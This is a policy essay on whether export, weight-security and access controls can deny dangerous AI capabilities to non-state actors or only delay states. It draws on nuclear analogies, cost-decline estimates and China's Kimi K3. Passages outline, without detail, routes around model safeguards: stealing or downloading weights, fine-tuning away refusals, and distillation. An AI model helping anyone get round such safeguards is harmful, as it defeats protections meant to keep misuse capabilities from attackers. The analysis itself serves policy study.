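# Training capacity as the dividing line between states and non-state actors in denying access to dangerous AI

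## The claim that only states can rebuild frontier AI

Governments and AI companies restrict access to the most capable AI models because they fear some people would use them for things like designing a pathogen, attacking a power grid or giving a hostile army an advantage. Companies refuse certain requests and guard the files that make up their models, and the United States limits sales of advanced chips to China. According to one argument, the effect of these controls depends on whom they target. A state with its own researchers and computing power can in time rebuild whatever others withhold, so controls only postpone when it gets a capability. Terrorists, criminals and small groups cannot rebuild these models. They depend on models that others have released, leaked or failed to protect, so a control can keep a capability from them for as long as it lasts.

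If the argument is right, a government can keep AI-designed pathogens out of terrorists' hands, but it can only delay a large rival in gaining the same knowledge.

### Models, weights and the ways to get them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. At bottom it is a very large mathematical function, and its behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. The developer starts with weights that produce nonsense, feeds the model text with the next fragment hidden, compares the model's guess with the real fragment, and nudges every weight so as to make the error smaller. Repeated over an enormous body of text, this is training. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that the process takes, counted in FLOP. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe developers of cutting-edge models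 who run tens of thousands of AI chips for months and use energy on the scale of the Hiroshima explosion. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran the data company Scale AI.)

Training a model produces a file of weights. Running the model, called inference, takes far less hardware than training it. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough hardware can therefore use the model without asking its developer, and can train it a little further to remove its refusals. Developers of open-weight models publish the file for anyone to download, while developers of closed models keep it on their own servers and sell access.

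An actor can get a given capability in five ways. It can train a model from scratch. It can distil one by training it on a stronger model's outputs, which takes much less compute. It can download open weights. It can steal closed weights, by hacking or with an insider's help. Or it can rent access from the developer, who can then monitor its use and cut it off. Renting is cheap. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a Brookings Institution collection of essays by American and Chinese authors, Chan puts the price of using a frontier model at several hundred dollars.

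Training from scratch is the only one of the five routes that does not depend on someone else's model. An actor who distils, downloads, steals or rents must first find a model that is capable enough and within reach.

### The argument in steps

Set out as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Training a frontier model takes a large stock of advanced chips, the electrical power to run them, a great deal of money, and people with scarce skills.
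2. Some states have all of these or can assemble them.
3. Terrorists, criminals and small groups do not have them and cannot assemble them.
4. An actor that has them can rebuild a capability that others withhold.
5. An actor that lacks them can get the capability only from a model that somebody else trained.
6. Therefore, controls on existing models delay the states in premise 2 and can deny the groups in premise 3.

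Denial can work against non-state actors only if every owner of a sufficiently capable model keeps it closed, guards the weights and screens customers. If one owner publishes the weights, denial fails for everyone, whatever the other owners do. Denial may also stop working over time, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls, and a group that cannot afford a training run this year may be able to afford an equivalent one later.

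Premise 3 is narrower than the claim that only states can rebuild frontier AI. Taken literally, that claim is false, because private companies train most frontier models, and a company is a non-state actor in the ordinary sense of a person or organisation that is not a government. The argument still holds if one adds that these companies do not intend mass harm and answer to a government that could stop them, but these are assumptions about motive and law, not about chips.

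Premise 2 can also be challenged because some controls reduce a state's ability to rebuild frontier AI. Guarding weights leaves a rival state's chips, power stations and engineers in place, but a tight enough embargo on chips would make the state unable to rebuild. Whether controls only delay a state therefore depends on which control is used.

### Deterrence for rivals, nonproliferation for everyone else

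Hendrycks and colleagues base a national strategy on a similar division, with deterrence for rival powers and nonproliferation for terrorists. They call the deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a standoff in which a government that bids for sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks) must expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage could range from insiders tampering with the training, through cyberattacks on cooling and power, to missile strikes on data centres. They treat the two groups differently because, they argue, the threat of sabotage influences a government's intentions, whereas rogue actors are less predictable, so the only safe course is to limit what they are able to do.

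Nonproliferation has three parts. Compute security means knowing where the high-end chips are and stopping smugglers. Information security means protecting weights and research ideas. AI security covers the safeguards on models the public can use, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and checking who the customers are.

The argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* is close to the argument from training capacity, but it divides actors by whether threats can restrain them. The paper warns about rogue regimes with large stocks of chips as well as extremist factions. It would group a reckless government with terrorists even if that government could train a model.

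Capacity matters more directly to how well they think a company should protect its weights. They want companies to defend against well-resourced terrorist organisations and insiders who would leak a model on principle, but they regard defence against the most capable states as implausible. Closing every route for espionage by such states could take years of extreme effort. At most American AI companies, they say, a double-digit percentage of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and many of their colleagues would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing these people would send their talent abroad, and the remaining staff would have to move to an isolated site. These measures would slow the United States down and, in their view, make sabotage by rivals more likely.

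They also argue that theft by a rival superpower is concerning, but that publishing weights that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse, because the capability is then "irreversibly proliferated" to people much more likely to build a bioweapon. That ranking is plausible for pathogens, which a superpower has good reasons not to release. It is less persuasive for capabilities that a superpower would gladly use. For those, theft removes whatever delay the state would have faced had it needed to train the model itself, leaving only deterrence to prevent their use.

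Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, separates the same two dangers but treats the state differently. In July 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* that his primary concern was that authoritarian governments, with the Chinese Communist Party as the most capable example, might build models more powerful than the American ones and use them for permanent military superiority or for repression at home. He argued that this danger does not depend on whether such a government publishes its weights, and that the most dangerous model may be one "trained in secret" and given only to the army and the security ministry. His secondary concern is the misuse of powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and the possibility that the models themselves behave badly. He thinks open weights do matter here, because developers can hardly put guardrails on them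 or monitor their use, and nobody can recall them.

His remedies follow the same split. He wants to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from the authoritarian state and stop industrial-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. To guard against misuse, he wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and he accepts that the tests would need China's participation to work.

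His confidence in chip controls is compatible with the claim that controls can only delay a state. An embargo might keep a state behind the leader indefinitely and still let it reach each level of capability the leader has passed, months or years later. Military superiority depends on the gap, so a lasting gap is a real success for that purpose. But designing a pathogen takes only a fixed level of skill, so it matters little that someone else is further ahead.

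Anthropic, Amodei's company, sells access to closed models and competes with cheap open-weight ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that critics accuse Anthropic of criticizing open models for that reason. Amodei replies that he opposes banning American firms from using Chinese open-weight models, the measure that would shield Anthropic from competition. He adds that a ban would not affect misuse, since bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. This is a fair reply about the ban, but the measures he does support also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so his forecast of what chip controls can achieve needs checking against independent evidence.

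The two positions also differ over secrecy. A government cannot deter a project it has not noticed. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on espionage, inspections and satellite images, which they say make undeclared data centres easy to detect. If they are right, a large training run is hard to carry out in secret, and Amodei's primary concern is somewhat less serious. But nobody has publicly shown that this is true for a state determined to hide a training run.

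### The nuclear model

The division between states and non-state actors is older than AI, and in nuclear policy it has a physical basis. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which do not occur in nature in usable form and are difficult to produce. For this reason, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Terrorism Overview* concludes that terrorists could plausibly get a bomb only with a stolen weapon or with material that someone else has made. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) describes building and running the production plants as "outside the reach of non-state actors", but accepts that a group with highly enriched uranium might be able to build a crude device. As little as 25 kilograms would be enough, and 22 countries hold at least a kilogram of highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium.

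Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist in nuclear security, told Canadian parliamentarians that more than 90 per cent of the labour and money in the Manhattan Project went into making the nuclear material and the rest into the bomb, according to the record on openparliament.ca. Tobey, a former American nonproliferation official, reduces the options for terrorists and rogue states to making, stealing or buying.

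In the analogy with nuclear weapons, training corresponds to enrichment, the weights to the enriched uranium, and inference to assembling a crude device from material already in hand. On this picture, the reason to guard the weights from terrorists is that they cannot make their own. Hendrycks and colleagues instead treat chips as the fissile material of AI. Chips seem closer to the enrichment plant, since they are needed to produce the weights. A group that has already stolen the weights needs comparatively few chips.

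The same history also gives reason to worry about states. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states could build the basic gas centrifuge, a 1960s machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, without foreign help or any material that export controls could stop. He compares two plants in a passage reproduced by Milan (2025) in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people at its peak, covered forty-four acres under one roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A centrifuge plant that makes enough for one bomb a year needs a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians, would fit in a school cafeteria, runs on one diesel generator, and in 2014 might have cost as little as $20 million.

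Kemp had studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. In MIT News' *3 Questions* he said that the technical barrier had disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s and that there was no way left to stop countries from building suitable centrifuges. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his count of 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. He told MIT News that running a research and development programme at all is still hard, and he named Libya and possibly Iraq as states held back by their own institutions. Most of the countries that could build a bomb have chosen not to, and he advised working on why states want one.

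Some dispute his conclusion. Peter Jenkins's reply, *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, calls the article well researched but notes that American nuclear experts have disagreed since 1945 over whether to control supply or influence motives, and does not expect one article to settle the question. The way centrifuges spread also gives some reason for doubt. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces one line from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Some states could have developed the machine alone, but that does not mean that these did, and controls on suppliers might break a chain of transfers.

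Kemp's history supports the claim that states can rebuild frontier AI but casts doubt on the claim that non-state actors cannot. Technical progress shrank enrichment plants from the size of a town, as at Oak Ridge, to the size of a cafeteria, and similar progress in AI could make premise 3 false. Yet ten years after Kemp's $20 million estimate, the National Academies still judged enrichment to be beyond non-state actors, so a low price evidently does not put a technology within every group's reach. Perhaps the difficulty of organising research, which Kemp found to be the obstacle in Libya, is even greater for a group with no universities, no industry and a need to hide. If so, the need for skilled people may still keep such groups from training AI models after they can get the money and chips.

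### Where the analogy breaks

Model weights, unlike uranium, can be copied. A thief who takes 25 kilograms of uranium leaves the owner with less, and a group that uses the uranium in a bomb no longer has it. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, can pass the file to any number of others, and still has it after using it. Each uranium theft is therefore a separate danger of limited size, whereas a single release of weights can supply every group that wants them. Governments can also reduce the danger from existing uranium. According to the National Academies, 32 countries and Taiwan have cleared all their highly enriched uranium from their territory, and engineers can dilute such uranium into reactor fuel, but nobody can recall or neutralize weights that strangers have already downloaded.

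Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor to the same collection as Chan, argues on related grounds that nuclear nonproliferation does not transfer to AI, because AI has low barriers to entry, copies easily and is thoroughly commercial. This is right about the use of AI but much less so about frontier training, where the barrier is high. Michael O'Hanlon similarly argues in the collection that computers lack the large physical footprint that makes arms control easier, but a cluster of tens of thousands of chips does have one.

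AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that companies rent frontier models to the public, so they need safeguards and identity checks to prevent misuse by customers, a task with no counterpart in nuclear policy. This commerce also weakens the kind of restraint Kemp relies on. A government that gives up the bomb keeps its trade and alliances, and often improves them, whereas one that gave up frontier AI would lose a product that its firms sell and its offices use.

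The value of the argument therefore depends on three particulars. The first is the length of the delay, since a control that holds a state back for three months has a different value from one that does so for five years. The second is which states belong in premise 2. Chan notes that American and Chinese laboratories develop and operate the vast majority of the top models. That leaves nearly two hundred governments whose ability to rebuild anything is in doubt, and whose position may be closer to a private group's than to China's. The third is whether premise 3 covers everyone who is not a government. A cult with a fortune and trained chemists, a company set up and staffed by a rich founder, and volunteers who pool their machines are all non-state actors, and it is far from obvious that they all lack the same things.

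## How fast the cost of rebuilding a capability falls: RAND's 2026 model

Cost is one of the main things stopping a small group from training a frontier model, and the cost of any given level of performance falls every year. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), written by Tobias Sytsma for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, examines how this affects a government's attempt to keep a dangerous capability from people it distrusts. In his deliberately simple framework, AI spreads to those who find a capability worth its price.

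### Why an unchanged control weakens

In the model, each actor tries to acquire a capability if it is worth more to the actor than it would cost to get. Once a frontier developer has demonstrated the capability, that cost falls as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads, so more actors try to acquire it. The government will tolerate only some of this access, so it needs more enforcement as more actors seek the capability. Controls can therefore weaken without any change in policy, and they break down when enforcement costs more than the government can sustain.

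Suppose, for illustration, that ten actors value a capability at more than $500 million, a hundred at more than $50 million and a thousand at more than $5 million, and that the government is willing to let only the first ten have it. If the capability costs $500 million, the government has nobody to stop. At $50 million it has to stop 90 actors, and at $5 million it has to stop 990. If each actor costs the same to watch, enforcement costs eleven times as much at $5 million as at $50 million.

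In Sytsma's model, a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, so falling costs alone are not enough to make it fail. Policy can influence two of the three conditions. Sytsma recommends that governments raise the cost of acquisition, through export controls or rules on access to cloud computing, and invest in enforcement whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. Screening customers at a few large cloud companies would probably scale better than following each suspect. He expects these measures to delay the spread of a capability for a limited time and doubts that they can contain it permanently.

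Raising the price matters most to actors for whom the capability is worth only slightly more than it costs. An actor that values it at ten times the price will still pay if the price doubles. A great power that thinks its security depends on AI presumably values the capability far above its price, which fits the claim that controls can delay such a state but not dissuade it. A terrorist may also value a capability very highly but be unable to pay for it, so for groups with little money, the date when the price falls to what they have matters more.

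### How long a group has to wait

A simple formula, which is not part of Sytsma's model, gives a rough date. If training a model with a certain capability costs C today and the cost falls by a factor g each year, then after t years it costs C divided by g to the power t. Setting this equal to the group's budget B and solving for t gives the waiting time in years:

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts training programmes in the 2026 frontier class at hundreds of millions of dollars, so C is set at $500 million here. If B is $5 million, a large sum for a terrorist cell but affordable for a wealthy cult, the cost has to fall by a factor of 100. The group waits about 4.2 years if the cost falls threefold each year, 2.6 years if it falls sixfold, 1.7 if sixteenfold and 1.1 if sixtyfold.

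Because of the logarithms, large differences in money become modest differences in time. At g = 3, a group with a tenth of another's budget waits 2.1 years longer. A control that doubles the price for everyone adds about seven and a half months at g = 3 and two months at g = 60. So the rate of decline matters more than the group's wealth or the severity of the control, and it is the number researchers disagree on most.

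### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

Most of the decline comes from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that lower the compute needed for a fixed capability. *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap* illustrates this with the transformer, the design behind current language models, introduced in 2017. Earlier models read a sentence one word at a time, so most of a developer's processors sat idle until the previous word was finished. A transformer processes all the words at once, which probably made a given amount of compute more than seven times as effective. Its inventors published the method, so later developers got the same gain without repeating the research.

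The estimate of threefold a year comes from Ho and colleagues (2024). According to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), they used data from 2012 to 2023 and measured the compute needed for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They left out most of post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and to reason through a problem before answering.

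The sixfold figure comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) linked the results of many tests to place models on one scale of capability, then estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given score had fallen. Epoch's researchers checked the estimate by looking for newer models that matched older ones with less compute. The reductions they found ranged from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, but they call this check quite unreliable because they had so little data. For the group with $5 million, that range means a wait of between nine months and more than six and a half years. The researchers also point out that a careless analyst could get an improvement of about 240 million times a year (5 to the twelfth power) by taking a model that needs a fifth of the compute of one released a month earlier and compounding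 the difference over twelve months.

The highest figures, 16 to 60 times a year, come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in December 2025. The paper covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. It fits a line to the models that needed the least compute for their level of capability at each date.

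The estimates differ partly because they count different things. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training adds a threefold gain each year. Multiplied by the threefold gain in pre-training, this gives ninefold, close to the median of Epoch's direct check. The remaining gap to 16 or 60 must have other causes, and several are plausible. Algorithms may have improved faster after 2023. Developers may also have tuned later models to the tests, or the test questions may have leaked into the training data, so that a small model appears to match a large one without being as useful. Reasoning models shift part of the cost from training to inference, which the calculation leaves out. Finally, a line through the most efficient models tracks the best results of any laboratory, which a new and secretive group would be unlikely to match.

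Another possible cause is that some recent small models owe part of their efficiency to training on text that stronger models produced. If so, a high estimate of g partly measures distillation, and a non-state actor cut off from stronger models would wait longer to rebuild a capability than the formula gives at g = 16 or 60.

| Yearly fall (g) | Source of the estimate | What it covers | Wait from $500 million to $5 million | Time bought by doubling the price |
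|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 4.2 years | 7.6 months |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Models on a common scale of test results | 2.6 years | 4.6 months |
| 16 | *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, low end | Most efficient models, 2023–2025, with post-training | 1.7 years | 3 months |
| 60 | The same, high end | The same | 1.1 years | 2 months |

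A rate between 3 and 10 seems most defensible for a group that has to work from scratch, which puts the wait at two to four years. These rates cover only methods. Hardware also gets cheaper, by about 1.3 times a year according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which shortens the wait at g = 3 from 4.2 to 3.4 years. The formula also assumes a constant rate, but *Mechanisms to Verify* raises the possibility that AI systems will speed up research on algorithms by taking over some of it. Inspectors looking for dangerous training runs would then have to watch smaller and smaller clusters of chips, which is the growing enforcement burden in Sytsma's model.

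*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models how much such a wait is worth by comparing the broad release of a model with controlled access to it. Under control, an adversary still gets the capability eventually, at an uncertain date and at an average rate of λ per year. If future harm is discounted at a rate of ρ per year, the share of the adversary's harm that remains despite the control is λ/(λ + ρ). With an illustrative ρ of 10 per cent, the control prevents about 30 per cent of the harm from an adversary who would need 4.2 years on average to get the capability, and about 10 per cent from one who would need 1.1 years. If the adversary could never get it alone, λ is zero and the control prevents all of the harm, so denial is the limiting case of a very long delay.

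In the same model, the case for broad release grows steadily stronger as λ rises, because defenders also gain from access. For some values of the other quantities, release becomes the better policy once λ passes a threshold. The calculation assumes that a capability stays equally harmful for ever once the adversary has it. If defences improve during the wait, these percentages understate the value of the delay.

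### What the price of a training run leaves out

The formula uses the price of one successful run, but a laboratory also pays for many runs that fail. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

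Denain and Wu then compared OpenAI with two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. They estimated the cost of the final runs by dividing the number of operations used to train each released model by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiplying the result by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They assumed that pre-training uses 15 to 35 per cent of the chip's peak speed. The final runs came to 9.6 per cent of research compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai.

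The figure for MiniMax is uncertain because about 40 per cent of the company's estimated training cost comes from one model, Hailuo 02, whose estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs' share drops to about 12 per cent, though Denain and Wu regard this as a lower bound. They also warn that they measured spending, not operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

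If a group had to repeat all of OpenAI's exploration, C would be $5 billion instead of $500 million, which adds 2.1 years to the wait at g = 3 and 1.3 years at g = 6. But a follower can skip much of the exploration. Denain and Wu explain that it can read what others publish, pick up rumours, study how a leading model behaves or train on its outputs, and that sometimes just knowing something is possible helps. Followers should therefore spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax, which Anthropic accuses of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude, fits this prediction. Z.ai does not clearly fit, and three companies are too few to settle the matter. For a group that starts today, the wait at g = 3 is therefore between 4.2 years, if it repeats none of the exploration, and 6.3 years, if it repeats all of it.

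The two Chinese companies also spent far more than the group's $5 million budget. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year and Z.ai $216 million, or 28 and 43 times as much, though both could learn from the leaders and rent chips openly. They were trying to compete with current models, which costs more than matching an old one, so the comparison makes the group's task look harder than it is. Even so, no company in this small sample spent anywhere near as little as $5 million.

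Chips are harder for a secretive group to get than the formula implies. At $2 an hour, $5 million rents about a thousand chips for 100 days, or 2.5 million chip-hours. At the midpoint of Denain and Wu's assumptions on chip use, that provides roughly 2 × 10^24 operations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so $5 million buys about a tenth of GPT-4's training. If training methods improve threefold each year, they would have made up that shortfall by about the spring of 2025. On paper, a group with $5 million can already train a model as good as GPT-4 was. But it has to find a company willing to rent it a thousand advanced chips for three months without asking what they are for, and Sytsma's rules on cloud access would apply to that rental.

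The formula also leaves out the cost of staff, and the few engineers who have trained large models can earn a great deal legally. No estimate of g accounts for the difficulty of running a research programme, which held back Libya's centrifuge effort, and falling compute costs do little to reduce it.

These omissions all make the formula overestimate a group's chances of training its own model. But the formula also leaves out cheaper ways to get an equally capable model. A group may be able to download an open-weight model, or distil one, long before it can afford the training run. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical countermeasures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive for distillation and that governments may need broader policies.

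Controls can also push people from one route to another. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026), a companion to Sytsma's study, models users who choose between channels that a government can and cannot monitor. Changing the relative cost sometimes steers them into the monitored channel, sometimes achieves little and sometimes increases uncontrolled spread. If identity checks made renting a model slow and expensive, for instance, some customers would switch to open weights, which nobody monitors. The waiting time in the formula is therefore an estimate for an actor with no better option, and the price of training limits how long denial can last.

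### A fixed level and the moving frontier

By the time a group can reach the level of today's best model, the best model will be much better. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) separate two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more actors afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect gives every actor, including the leaders, better performance for the money it already spends. A laboratory with a large budget therefore tends to reach new capabilities first and can stay ahead while older ones spread to others.

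The leaders also keep spending more. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and on that trend single runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. By the formula, a group with a constant budget of $5 million can afford today's $500 million level after 4.2 years if g is 3. The level that the frontier reaches a year from now will initially cost $1.75 billion, and the group can afford it 5.3 years after that, or 6.3 years from now. The group therefore needs more than two years to make the progress that the frontier makes in one, and even at g = 60 it needs 1.3 years. Faster algorithmic progress lets the group reach each level sooner, but it still falls further behind if its budget does not grow.

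A state can raise its budget, at least for a time. *Sovereign by necessity?* concludes that a determined state can "always build last year's model", which is useful but by definition lags what its adversaries may have. A model that cost $500 million would cost about $167 million a year later at g = 3, or $83 million at g = 6, which many governments could pay. "Always" is too strong, since money does not guarantee chips or engineers. Still, a state that wants a certain capability can wait for its cost to fall, whereas one that wants to stay level with the leader has to match the leader's spending every year.

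The price of using a model has also fallen. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected current and past prices for running models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. They found that the price of a given level of performance has dropped very quickly, but that much of the progress on advanced tests has come from models that cost more to run.

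### Which of the two matters for an attack

Designing a pathogen takes only a fixed level of skill, so the key date is when AI with that skill becomes cheap to train. *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap* predicts that by the early 2030s a leading laboratory could afford to train an AI able to give expert scientific advice, and that by the end of that decade the cost would probably drop to single-digit millions. These dates depend on a very uncertain estimate of the compute required, but the cost would follow the same pattern if the dates shifted.

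Cyberattacks are different because the target is software that its owner can repair. Leicht, in *Cut Off* (2026), criticises the belief that countries without their own frontier models can manage with good-enough ones. That belief assumes, among other things, that defenders get access to a model before attackers do. Leicht takes Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a leading cybersecurity model, as a sign that economic and security constraints will soon limit access to frontier models. An attacker with a two-year-old model would probably achieve little against a bank or an intelligence agency that uses the newest model to find its own flaws.

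Many owners fix their software slowly or not at all, however. A hospital still running ten-year-old software remains vulnerable to a fixed level of skill, as the human body does to a virus. Relative capability therefore matters for attacks on well-defended targets, while fixed capability matters for attacks on neglected ones, which criminals can choose. According to Thompson's slides, published by the World Bank, the outcome depends on how good small models become. If they also have advanced capabilities, both the developing world and cybercriminals get better tools.

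The distinction also affects what a government should do with the time that a control gains. Sytsma advises using it to build defences and to control the inputs that turn an AI capability into a harm, since these may stay scarce and governable after the models have spread. For a pathogen, these inputs include laboratory equipment, biological materials and practical experience. A cyberattack needs few physical inputs, so defence against it has to rely mostly on repairing software. Toner goes further in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, arguing that a serious nonproliferation regime for AI would be ineffective and would damage freedom. She would concentrate on making society more resilient.

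Her proposal is easier to combine with the case for controls than her title suggests. If defenders get a capability two years before attackers and use that time to repair the flaws it exposes, attackers will find less to attack when they get it, and the delay will have achieved much of what denial would. Without those repairs, the delay only postpones the attack.

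## China under chip controls: Kimi K3 and the length of the delay

China is the best test of the claim that controls can only delay a capable state. It has universities, engineers, power stations and a chip industry. The one input it cannot yet make well enough at home is advanced AI chips, which the United States has restricted for four years. In July 2026 a Beijing company with roughly 300 employees released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones. The controls did not deny China that level of capability, but it is less clear how long they delayed it and whether controls with fewer gaps would have achieved more.

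### Four years of chip controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the fastest AI chips and the machines that make them. The limits covered both a chip's speed and how quickly it exchanges data with other chips, because a training run spreads its work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, designed the H800 with slower links for the Chinese market and sold it there until the department tightened the rule a year later. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, trained its earlier model Kimi K2 on H800s, according to InfoQ (2025).

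In January 2026 the Trump administration loosened the rules for exporting the H200, the most capable chip of Nvidia's older Hopper generation, to China. Officials had previously refused licences by default, but now they judge each application separately, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Sales of the newer Blackwell generation stayed illegal, and Chinese policy also blocked Blackwell imports because Beijing wants to build up its own chip industry.

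Until late 2026, however, the rules mainly governed where a chip went, and a Chinese company could apparently rent Blackwell chips in a foreign data centre without breaking American law. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for certain overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Some operators already doing this need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), and the department will decide case by case. Kimi K3 predates this rule, so it is evidence of what a Chinese company could do while the controls had a large gap.

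### How good Kimi K3 was

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, most of them in 896 blocks called experts. Each fragment of text passes through about 16 experts and uses about 104 billion weights in total, according to Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese explanation of how Moonshot trained the model. Training therefore takes far less compute than the model's total size suggests. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) claims that the new architecture and training methods make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at converting compute into capability.

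Moonshot concedes that K3 trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest American models it compared. In Moonshot's results, the gap is small in programming and larger in knowledge. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, K3 scored 67.5, Fable 5 scored 70 and Sol scored 73. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model seven weeks older than K3, scored 59. On a broad exam of very hard academic questions, K3 scored 43.5 and Fable 5 scored 53.3.

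scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted the results and found K3 ahead of Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests, ahead of Sol on 19 and ahead of Fable 5 on 12. The author of that analysis also objects to Moonshot's selection. Vision and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools, make up 24 of the 35 tests. None covers cyberattacks, biology or long documents, and none is a serious mathematics test. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older.

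Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, judged that K3 matched the best public models of early 2026 in agentic coding, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. A rival's employee has little reason to overrate K3, so this is good evidence that it was no more than about half a year behind in agentic coding. Ball also doubted that it was cheap to run. In tests by Artificial Analysis, K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task, slightly less than Sol at $1.04 and about half as much as Opus 4.8.

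### The disputed hardware

Moonshot has not disclosed how many chips it used for K3's main training run, which type they were, or how long they ran. There are three competing accounts, and they could all be partly true.

Bloomberg's sources describe a cluster of around 20,000 Nvidia chips leased from Alibaba, one of Moonshot's main investors. Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock At Near Two-Month Highs* relays the report, which identifies the chips as H200s. Alibaba called the alleged supply of H200s "completely groundless", but did not deny providing 20,000 Nvidia chips or say which type they were. Moonshot and Nvidia declined to comment.

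Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* cites sources of The Information, an American technology publication, who say that Moonshot used chips held by two Chinese companies. They say neither company had enough for the whole job, so Moonshot had to link eight-chip servers across separate data centres. The article also reports a claim by Michael Kratsios of the White House that Moonshot had bought servers with the GB300, a Blackwell product, and had also used GB300s in Thailand. Buying the servers would have been illegal, but renting the chips in Thailand probably would not have been. The Commerce Department is investigating Chinese access to such chips. One of Bloomberg's sources confirmed that Moonshot gets Blackwell computing power through Southeast Asia, but it remains unclear whether it rents or buys.

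A rough calculation suggests that the Alibaba cluster alone could have done the main run. In 100 days at a quarter of peak speed, 20,000 Hopper chips would perform about 4 × 10^25 operations, twice the estimate for GPT-4. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight for each token. K3 has 104 billion active weights, so the cluster could process some 70 trillion tokens, which is ample for a model of this kind. K3's quality therefore does not prove that Moonshot used Blackwell chips. But the calculation does not refute the American claim, because the final run is usually a minority of research compute and Moonshot also had to serve its customers. More chips, in Thailand or elsewhere, would have helped with all of this.

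Every one of these accounts has Moonshot using American chips. K3 therefore cannot show that China could match it with Chinese hardware.

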